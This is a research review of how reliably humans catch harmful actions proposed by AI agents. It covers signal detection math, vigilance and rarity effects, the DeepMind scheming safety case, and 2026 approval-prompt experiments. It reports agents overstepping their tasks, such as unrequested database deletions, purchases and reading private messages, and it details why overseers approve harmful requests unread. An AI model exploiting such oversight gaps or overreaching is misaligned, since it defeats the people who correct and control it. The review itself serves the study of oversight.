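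Barrett and colleagues also dispute that human oversight has been reliable. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both changes went through normal channels and the usual controls failed, so neither incident required stealth.

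The CrowdStrike case is stronger than the Knight Capital one. Barrett and colleagues count a financial loss as severe above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was smaller than that, but they cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses from the CrowdStrike outage in the United Kingdom alone. Both cases were accidents, so they provide little evidence about whether ordinary oversight would catch a deliberate saboteur. But they show that one approved change can cause severe harm even when nobody is hiding anything, which contradicts the premise as Google DeepMind worded it.

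Even if oversight of employees worked well, it might not carry over to AI. Models act faster than people and can produce more work than anyone has time to review. Many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. Reviewers may also trust the model more over time, or loosen its permissions to save effort. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. If AI helps write the software that monitors AI, the oversight is no longer independent of AI.

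None of this shows that Gemini would cause severe harm, nor do Barrett and colleagues claim so. But if the premise fails, a model may need less stealth than the safety case assumes, and evidence that it is less stealthy than a top human is no longer enough to rule out severe harm. The argument then has to rest on Gemini's lack of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues find only weak support for that, partly because nine of the eleven tests all check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file.

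Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. In the original case, the company had conceded several of the review's points, including that oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people and that companies have economic reasons to weaken it, but maintained that its argument would hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues reply that the company neither measured the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they apply the stricter standard.

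One suggestion is to limit such a claim to settings with specified oversight, so that the safety case no longer applies if that oversight is missing. For an approval scheme, a developer could state who approves requests, how many they receive and what share of planted harmful requests they refuse.

The EU's AI Act also depends on human overseers. Article 14, as currently published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For certain biometric systems, at least two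 competent people must normally confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives later start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias.

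### How the risk adds up over many requests

A catch rate that sounds high may still be too low when there are many harmful requests. If the overseer catches each one independently with probability *d*, the chance of stopping all *n* of them is *dⁿ*. The server-maintenance agent makes about 25 harmful requests a year, so *n* is about 25 after one year and 250 after ten.

| Catch rate | Average misses in a year | Chance of stopping all 25 | Chance of stopping all 250 |
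|---|---|---|---|
| 0.136 | 21.6 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 7% | practically zero |
| 0.96 | 1 | 36% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 0.025 | 97.5% | 78% |

For a 95% chance of a year without a miss, the overseer needs a catch rate of about 0.998. To be 95% confident that the rate was that high, an experimenter would have to plant about 1,500 harmful requests and see the overseer refuse every one.

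The average catch rate is a reasonable measure when losses add up. If the agent misplaces log files that someone can restore, an overseer who misses twice as many harmful requests causes about twice the work. But a company that loses the only copy of its database can't make up for it by catching the next 24 harmful requests. For requests that could cause a loss like that, the measure that matters is the chance that the overseer never misses one.

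The average also counts every harmful request equally. Suppose one of the 25 would destroy the database and the other 24 would misplace log files. An overseer who catches only the 24 has a catch rate of 96% but loses the database, while one who catches only the dangerous request saves it with a catch rate of 4%. A single average doesn't show whether the overseer catches the most harmful requests, so irreversible actions need their own catch rate.

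The table assumes that misses are independent, but a person's habits carry over from one request to the next. Someone who approves any command that looks like yesterday's will approve every harmful command of that form. A whole team may also share habits because its members have had the same training and see the same prompts. Agents that run on the same model can add to the problem by describing a dangerous action to every team member in the same misleading way.

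Suppose nine overseers in ten catch everything and the tenth catches nothing. Their average catch rate is 0.9, as in the second row of the table, but a company that hires one of them at random has a 90% chance of a year without a miss, compared with 7% if misses were independent. It also has a 10% chance that all 25 harmful requests go through, which would almost never happen with independent misses. Clustering leaves the average number of misses unchanged but concentrates them among a few overseers or requests, so a company with a clean record may not yet have received the request that its overseer always approves.

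Shared habits are most harmful when a second reviewer is supposed to catch what the first one missed. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of harmful requests would together miss 1%, and have a 78% chance of stopping all 25. If instead 5% of harmful requests look harmless to everyone, and each reviewer independently misses 5.3% of the rest, each still catches 90%. But together they miss about 5.3% of all harmful requests, and their chance of stopping all 25 falls to 26%. Adding more such reviewers can't raise that chance above 28%.

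### What remains when the human is unreliable

| Claim | Premise about the human | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| An obedient, cautious agent leaves the human no worse off than a neutral outcome, on average | The human orders a stop whenever their information calls for one | The agent still obeys; the average can fall below the value of a shutdown by up to *m*·*s* |
| An agent that asks a mentor avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, with ever rarer questions | The mentor answers consistently and is almost always safe | With a consistent but unsafe mentor, the agent is guaranteed to be only about as safe as the mentor; with an inconsistent one, the theorem doesn't apply |
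| A robot that asks when its prediction set doesn't settle on one option completes at least 1 − ε of its tasks | The human always picks the correct option if it is there, and otherwise stops the robot | The set still contains the correct option at least 1 − ε of the time; the robot completes at least 1 − ε − *r*·*e* of its tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming | Ordinary oversight stops anyone without a top human's stealth | The argument that the model lacks situational awareness, for which the reviewers found weak support |

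## Why overseers approve without looking

An overseer can let a harmful request through by not examining it, or by examining it and approving it anyway. Psychologists have studied both kinds of miss for decades, mostly in people who watch radar screens, search luggage or read mammograms. Much of the behavior they found is an ordinary response to long runs of harmless cases, and some of it is sensible.

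### How much suspicion should trigger a refusal

Signal detection theory describes decisions like these with two numbers, *s* and *k*. Suppose every request an overseer examines arouses some level of suspicion. For harmless requests, these levels form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For harmful requests, they form a bell curve of the same width centred on *s*. The overseer refuses any request whose level of suspicion is above a threshold *k*.

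The distance *s* is the overseer's sensitivity, or how well they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It depends on what the request shows and on what the overseer knows. The threshold *k*, called the criterion, is the amount of suspicion it takes to make them refuse. A permissive overseer has a high *k*. Adding the lapse rate ℓ gives the catch rate *d* and the rate of false refusals *f*:

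*d* = (1 − ℓ)·Φ(*s* − *k*)

*f* = (1 − ℓ)·Φ(−*k*)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Lowering *k* raises both rates, so an overseer with a given sensitivity can catch more harmful requests only by refusing more harmless ones.

The best threshold is the point at which refusing and approving have the same expected cost. A suspicion score of *x* is e^(*s*·*x* − *s*²/2) times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. Refusing is better when this ratio exceeds β, which is the odds that a request is harmless, multiplied by the cost of a false refusal and divided by the cost of a false approval. Solving for *x* gives

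*k* = *s*/2 + ln β / *s*.

The server-maintenance agent makes one harmful request in 2,000. If its overseer has a sensitivity of 2 and refuses every request that scores above 1, halfway between the two curves, they catch 84% of the harmful ones. But if a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, β is 1,999/100, or about 20, and the best threshold is 1 + 3.0/2, or about 2.5. At that threshold, an overseer who reads every request attentively catches only 31% of the harmful ones.

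| Cost of a false approval, in false refusals | Best threshold | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 5% | 7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 31% | 310 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 74% | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 96% | 21,000 |

In the second row, approving all 50,000 requests in a year does as much harm as 2,500 false refusals, because 25 harmful actions go ahead. The best threshold lowers that to about 2,040. With the threshold at 1, only four harmful actions go ahead, but the overseer wrongly refuses about 7,900 harmless requests, and the total rises to about 8,300. Permissiveness can therefore be reasonable when harmful requests are rare, and telling this overseer to be stricter would do more harm than good.

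The table also shows where permissiveness is a mistake. If the harmful action would destroy the only copy of a database, it may well do 10,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, and the overseer should refuse nearly half of all requests that could have that effect. Few people would put up with that. It is more practical to make false refusals less harmful, for example by letting the overseer open the folder before deciding, or to raise the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 3 and the relative harms in the second row, the catch rate is 69% with no more false refusals than before. With a sensitivity of 1, it is 0.6%, and the overseer would do about as well by approving everything.

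A low catch rate alone doesn't show whether the cause is low sensitivity, a high threshold or frequent lapses. With a sensitivity of 2, the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught fits both a threshold of 3.1 with no lapses and a threshold of 2.5 with a lapse rate of 56%. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses this limitation of detection rates for attention research generally.

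### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People become more permissive when danger is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for targets such as tools in cluttered pictures. When the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the same effect with road hazards, X-rayed luggage, mammograms and skin lesions.

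If the volunteers' sensitivity stayed the same, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% means they raised their threshold by about 0.95. The ideal increase under the formula is 2.3 for someone with a sensitivity of 2, if the consequences of errors are unchanged. By this estimate, people react to rarity less strongly than an ideal decision-maker would.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, nearly all of them laboratory experiments. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked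 the data needed to include them.

The shift was also larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing learn to expect nothing, and that laboratory studies with such feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces without it. The overseer of an AI agent is probably somewhere in between, because nobody tells them whether their decisions were right, but after nearly every approval they can see that the server still works.

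The best evidence from a workplace comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read the same 100 images in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed at the hospital.

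The two settings differed in more than rarity, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less motivated there. The researchers think the response to rarity is probably useful in everyday life, where doubting a report of something very unusual is usually wise, but may be harmful in screening.

Their figures also fit a different explanation. If the radiologists had only raised their threshold, false alarms should have dropped from 27% to about 10%. They dropped to 20%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A lapse rate of about 20%, with no change in threshold, would produce a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 21%, which is closer to the results. Fifty healthy cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, but a leading theory of visual search, which Caruso and colleagues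 describe, includes both mechanisms. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, and they also search for only a limited time before giving up. An overseer who stops reading a request after the first line is ending the search early in the same way.

Harm is rarer in approval schemes than in most of these experiments. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of rounds of a mobile game in which players search airport luggage, and found that detection fell steeply as items became rarer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%. The server agent's harmful requests, at 0.05%, would be in the rarer group.

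Those percentages are for each type of item, not for illegal items in general. So an overseer could quickly notice a familiar danger, such as a command that deletes a whole disk, and still miss an unusual one, such as a backup schedule change that will erase the copies next month. Players of a free game have little reason to be careful, so the gap may be smaller among people with something to lose.

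### Attention over a long watch

In psychology, vigilance means sustained attention to rare events, not a guarantee that the overseer will give a stop order in time, as Nayebi, like Carey and Everitt, assumes. Norman Mackworth began the research in 1943, when he was asked why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump. Detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

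Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 conditions from 42 studies and found an average drop in sensitivity of 0.71, measured against the random variation in scores. Thomson and colleagues later objected that the drop could be an illusion. When people already make almost no false alarms, a stricter threshold can reduce only their correct detections, and this shows up as a loss of sensitivity in the usual formulas.

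To test this, they asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals and included the names of some other animals to tempt them into false alarms. This produced enough false alarms to measure, and people's threshold for reporting a signal rose over time but their sensitivity didn't fall. Klein and Feltmate think it would go too far to conclude that sensitivity never falls. Still, other researchers reanalyzed a large set of existing data with a method that counts lapses separately, and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was actually lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues report that an earlier study using this method found that sensitivity fell, lapses increased and the threshold rose, but that later studies found robust evidence only for the last two.

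If the later studies are right, an overseer's ℓ and *k* rise during a long session while *s* stays roughly the same. Clearer prompts would then help only when the overseer reads them, which happens less often as the session goes on.

The double jump on Mackworth's clock was over in a moment, whereas an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. In 1971, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the studies available at the time that detection doesn't decline over a watch when signals stay visible. The decline may therefore affect someone who follows an agent's activity live more than someone who answers prompts. The effect of rarity doesn't depend on signals being brief, since the radiologists could look at each mammogram for as long as they wanted.

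### Does the laboratory exaggerate the decline?

Peter Hancock, a critic of this research, argues that experimenters create the decline themselves by making volunteers do a dull task that they didn't choose and that has no consequences if they fail. Hemmerich and colleagues describe evidence that supports him. Sensitivity did not decrease with time when the task was to find signs of cancer in mammograms.

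In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) examined records of more than 170,000 cases assessed by seven readers at one English centre. The readers asked women to return for further tests 2.3% more often in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. This small change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean the readers became less accurate, and a difference of that size would hardly matter to the server agent's owner.

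Hemmerich and colleagues reply to Hancock that similar declines occur outside the laboratory. Drivers of automated cars become worse at noticing critical events over time, even in realistic conditions, and so do people who carry out surveillance or military monitoring.

Hancock's objection probably applies less to approval schemes than to cancer screening. Mammogram readers are specialists who chose the work and know that a miss could kill someone. A user who has asked an agent to tidy up a server didn't choose to read approval prompts and wants the agent to finish. Reading them is closer to the imposed, dull task that Hancock blames. His objection also does little to weaken the evidence for the effect of rarity, because Evans and colleagues found that effect among specialists at work.

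### Habit and trust in the machine

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal, even when they aren't tired. It is one of the older explanations for the decline over a watch. Klein and Feltmate trace this explanation to Jane Mackworth, who linked the decline to the brain's weakening response to repeated stimuli. The evidence comes mostly from tones and flashes, and it supports the link only loosely. But approval prompts are repetitive enough that they could produce habituation, because a dangerous request appears in the same box, with the same two buttons, as the thousands of harmless requests before it.

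Habit can affect an overseer's movements as well as their attention. Caruso and colleagues list automatic motor responses among the factors that affect how often people miss rare targets. Someone who has pressed "approve" forty times in a row may press it again before they finish reading the request.

Trust also raises the lapse rate, because people check a system less when it usually works (automation complacency). Automation bias affects those who do read the request, because they start by assuming the action is fine. The request makes this worse by presenting the agent's choice before the overseer has formed a view. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision first. They also cite research in which experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do.

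*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on both problems and finds them in experts as well as beginners. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention, as they normally do for someone who delegates work to an agent.

Long before AI agents, aviation used "management by consent", in which automation proposes a step and the pilot has to agree before it goes ahead. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, tested airline pilots on descents in which an air traffic controller's instruction conflicted with the pilots' other goals, or the automation carried it out wrongly. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure. They were trained and knew the equipment, so general incompetence doesn't explain the result.

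In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in others it failed a visible check, and in others it passed the check but contained a hidden fault. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

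Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Both samples are small, and the second comes from only six people. If the pattern is real, one success was enough to undo the caution a failure had produced. By comparison, the server agent's overseer typically sees about 2,000 harmless requests between harmful ones.

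Asking overseers whether they are paying attention wouldn't reveal much, since participants were almost as confident when they missed a fault as when they fixed it. The time they took was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the difference must be time spent making the repair.

Careless approvals may also affect later versions of an agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For example, a developer who treats every approval as evidence of a good proposal would reward the agent for actions that nobody checked.

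### An hour for a thousand requests

Even an overseer without any of these weaknesses needs time to review requests. Suppose one person supervises five agents like the server agent, each making 200 requests a day, and sets aside an hour a day to review the requests. That leaves 3.6 seconds for each one. Spending two minutes on each would take more than 33 hours a day.

Mammogram readers are a useful comparison because they are fast, highly trained and look at images in a standard format, and two of them examine each woman's images separately. They assess about two women a minute, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. At that speed, an overseer would need more than eight hours to review a thousand requests.

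The overseer with one hour could read 30 requests carefully and approve the other 970 unread. If they pick the 30 at random, their lapse rate is 97%, and even with a sensitivity of 2 and the threshold of 2.5, they catch only 0.9% of harmful requests. If they instead glance at all 1,000, and glancing lowers their sensitivity to 1, they catch 0.6%. With so little time, they can do better only if something other than chance determines which requests they read. Both sensitivities are assumptions, but this conclusion doesn't depend much on them.

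Overseers who try harder but still take only a few seconds per request are unlikely to catch more problems. *Errors in visual search* reports that when targets are clearly visible, misses are almost entirely random and may be hard to reduce without more time and attention.

### Who pays for a careful review

Careful review can also cost more than it saves. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, as in the Oversight Game example, reviewing every request is worth the cost only if the harm from that one request exceeds 2,000 times the cost of a review. If a review takes two minutes of an overseer's time and costs $2, the threshold is $4,000, assuming the overseer catches every harmful request. At a catch rate of 31%, the threshold rises to about $12,900, before counting the cost of false refusals.

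A safer agent makes review harder to justify. If only one request in 20,000 were harmful, a harmful action would have to cause 40,000 dollars in damage, rather than 4,000, for review by a perfect overseer to be worth its cost. A company could reasonably respond by reviewing less, but it would then be less likely to catch the rare action that costs millions.

Reading speed matters for the same reason. In the earlier example, where a false approval does as much harm as 100 false refusals, attentive reading at the best threshold reduced the harm from errors by the equivalent of about 460 false refusals a year, across 50,000 requests. If a false refusal wastes ten minutes, reading a request saves 5.5 seconds on average. An overseer who takes longer than that to read each request would save time overall by approving everything unread.

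These calculations count the whole harm, but the overseer may bear little of it. An overseer who expects to suffer a tenth of the damage from a false approval, and all of the annoyance from a false refusal, will act as if the cost ratio were 10 instead of 100. Their best threshold then rises to 3.6, and their catch rate falls from 31% to 5%. A careful review is worth two dollars of their effort only if the harm exceeds 40,000 dollars. Someone who supervises an agent on their own computer bears all of the loss, but may not know how large it could be.

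Hemmerich and colleagues describe an opportunity-cost model that explains lapses of attention in similar terms. It holds that people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing a task against the other things they could be doing, and that their attention drifts because the task no longer seems worth it, not because they have used up a mental resource. This is one of several theories, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, write that explaining the decline in attention is still a central problem after more than 75 years. If the model is right, paying overseers for what they catch should help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* provides some evidence for this, reporting that rewards reduce misses of rare targets. But Hemmerich and colleagues note that when experimenters offered a reward during a long watch, performance improved only briefly.

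### What training and reminders can change

Training can raise sensitivity. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, many objects look very different on an X-ray, and airport screeners need both initial and repeated training to reach and maintain high detection rates. Knowledge of the subject also helps people oversee AI agents. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved 57% of hidden faults and beginners 17%, although each group had only a few people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. An overseer who doesn't know what a script does needs either knowledge of the subject or a request that explains the script.

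Reminders to be careful help much less. They failed in Mackworth's experiments, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations people form from experience affect their search differently from those they get from instructions, so a warning that danger is more common than it seems may not work either. An overseer told to expect trouble will soon learn from the requests that it is rare.

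*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues later tried for making people better at finding rare targets, including making searchers slow down, having them work in pairs and mixing in more common targets. The only method that increased detection of the rare targets was to give searchers short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it worked by lowering the threshold for reporting a target.

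The successful method changed what people saw rather than what they were told. Planted test requests apply the same idea to approval schemes. The other influences from the stream of requests are its length, the share of requests that are harmful, how alike they look and how much time there is for each. The agent's designer and the employer who decides how many agents one person supervises control most of these, and overseers control almost none.

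## How often people stop harmful actions by AI agents

Two experiments published in August 2026 tested how often people refuse harmful or unwanted requests when these are mixed with harmless ones. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while volunteers in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Both rates depend on what people saw and what else they had to do, so neither shows how often people stop harmful actions in general.

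### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

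Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (about 14%) refused. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate for such testers is likely between about 12% and 16%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check blocked the same share regardless of session length. The drop among testers looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have refused just as rarely at the start.

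If the decline is real, an overseer of the server-maintenance agent, which makes 200 requests a day, would catch fewer harmful requests than the overall rate of 13.6% suggests. An overseer who catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 each day and 5% among the other 150 catches 8% on average. That is two of the 25 harmful requests in a year, compared with three or four at the overall rate. This assumes that the overseer starts fresh every morning and doesn't get any worse after the fiftieth request.

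The testers worked in a disposable environment, where wiping a database harms nobody, so those who understood this had little reason to refuse. People whose own data was at risk might have read more carefully. Anthropic also gives no examples of the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check wrongly refused actions in this experiment, so the comparison covers only one kind of mistake. The company also sells the product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. An independent replication would make the figure much more convincing.

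Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent did something that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

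This suggests that manual approval is weak outside the test environment too. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would be misleading if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session differently.

### What an approval rate can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, a smaller share than a perfect overseer of the server agent would approve. Neither this approval rate nor the remaining 3% measures how often users stop harmful actions. If the server agent's overseer refused 3% of its requests, that would be 1,500 refusals a year, which could include all 25 harmful requests or none of them.

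Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, 13 times the rate for individual prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but a plan also gives them more to object to. A user can dislike the order of the steps or the choice of method, and rejecting the plan is a natural way to ask for changes. A command to list files leaves little room for such disagreements. The two rates therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from closer reading.

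### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a professional background in software supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of e-mail, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages. No real money or data was involved. The author registered the outcomes and main analyses in advance.

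One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a language model first allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, for sending or publishing, for deleting, and for reading private information.

| | Ordinary prompts | Automated review first | Own rules first |
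|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreaching actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions, they stopped 20 percentage points less than the group with ordinary prompts (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also stopped about 15 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Assignment wasn't fully random because the author recruited extra participants for the rules group alone late in the study, but the 94 participants recruited before then show the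 same pattern.

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" as their rule for actions that read private information. Every such action was overreach, so the rule would have blocked them all without delaying the day's tasks. Participants couldn't know in advance, however, which requests would come.

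The approval rate is high partly because participants who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it. This can't fully explain the rate, because even when the total includes actions that rules blocked, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% under ordinary prompts. The experiment doesn't show why, but participants may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, so any remaining requests were probably fine.

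Participants' earlier answers were a poor guide to what they approved. All participants first answered questions about eight example actions. In the rules group, 56 later requests involved overreach for which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. People in all three groups still reported a high degree of control.

The study also measured how often participants refused necessary actions, which Anthropic's results leave out. Under ordinary prompts, they refused about 6%. In the signal detection model, if nobody lapsed, this rate and the rate of stopping harmful actions imply a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a threshold of about 1.6. An overseer of the server agent with the same rates would stop 15 of the 25 harmful requests in a year but also refuse almost 3,000 harmless ones, about 12 every working day, which few users would accept.

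### Why the volunteers refused so much more

No experiment has put the same people in both situations, so the reasons for the gap between 13.6% and 60% are partly guesswork. The published results suggest that the number of prompts can explain only part of it. Even Anthropic's testers who saw the dangerous command early refused only about 17% of the time, so most of the gap was there before much fatigue could build up. In the simulated day, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't increase refusals either, although participants in that group may have relied on the model that handled the rest.

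Judging by the severity of the harm, Anthropic's testers should have refused more often than the volunteers. Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, while some of the overreach the volunteers saw was nearly harmless. Only 12% of participants with ordinary prompts refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome, but 79% refused a public post saying that the user was travelling. The volunteers evidently distinguished between the actions. If Anthropic's testers did the same, they either missed the danger in the command or didn't mind it in a test environment.

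The rarity of harmful actions is a plausible explanation for the difference. Seven of the 18 actions in the simulated day were overreach, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, making targets rare appeared to raise people's threshold for reporting one by about 0.95. The same increase would lower the volunteers' catch rate from 60% to about 24%. That would account for most of the difference if people judge requests the way they search pictures and the volunteers' errors came only from their threshold.

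The wording may also have mattered, because the volunteers read plain descriptions that included the amount, the recipient or the data involved, whereas the testers had to work out what a command would do. The testers also had coding to do, while the volunteers only had to supervise the assistant. Unlike the testers, the volunteers had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, which probably made them more cautious.

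Other experiments from 2026 also had mixed results. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites one in which people rarely noticed that someone was using a compromised agent to deceive them. In another, supervising an agent that operates a graphical interface helped people avoid manipulative designs but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

### Stepping in before the agent starts

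An overseer can also review the agent's plan before the agent starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. Computer-use agents click and type much as a person would. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person stayed involved.

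Agents attempted fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on plans. These strategies had a less clear effect on people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible.

When the catch rate is low, reducing the number of harmful requests can help a great deal. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the overseer of the server agent misses 21.6 of 25 harmful requests a year. Suppose that reviewing plans halved the number of harmful requests. The overseer would then miss 10.8. To miss that few with all 25 requests, they would have to raise their catch rate to 57%, about four times as high, and few remedies for inattention are likely to do that.

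Chen and colleagues also found that neither more involvement nor the means to intervene was enough to make supervision effective. Their interviews and comments suggest that people also had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a particular moment called for their judgement.

### How developers supervise agents in practice

A plan protects people only if the agent follows it, and developers often assume that it does. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They put time into drafting the plan with the agent because checking it took much less effort than checking the code.

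The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and checked the result instead. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not carry over to agents that work for hours. Many developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. Some also deferred to the agent in the areas they knew least about. One shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after deciding that every line looked right.

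Another developer, by contrast, read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Several developers checked prototypes less carefully, where a mistake would matter little.

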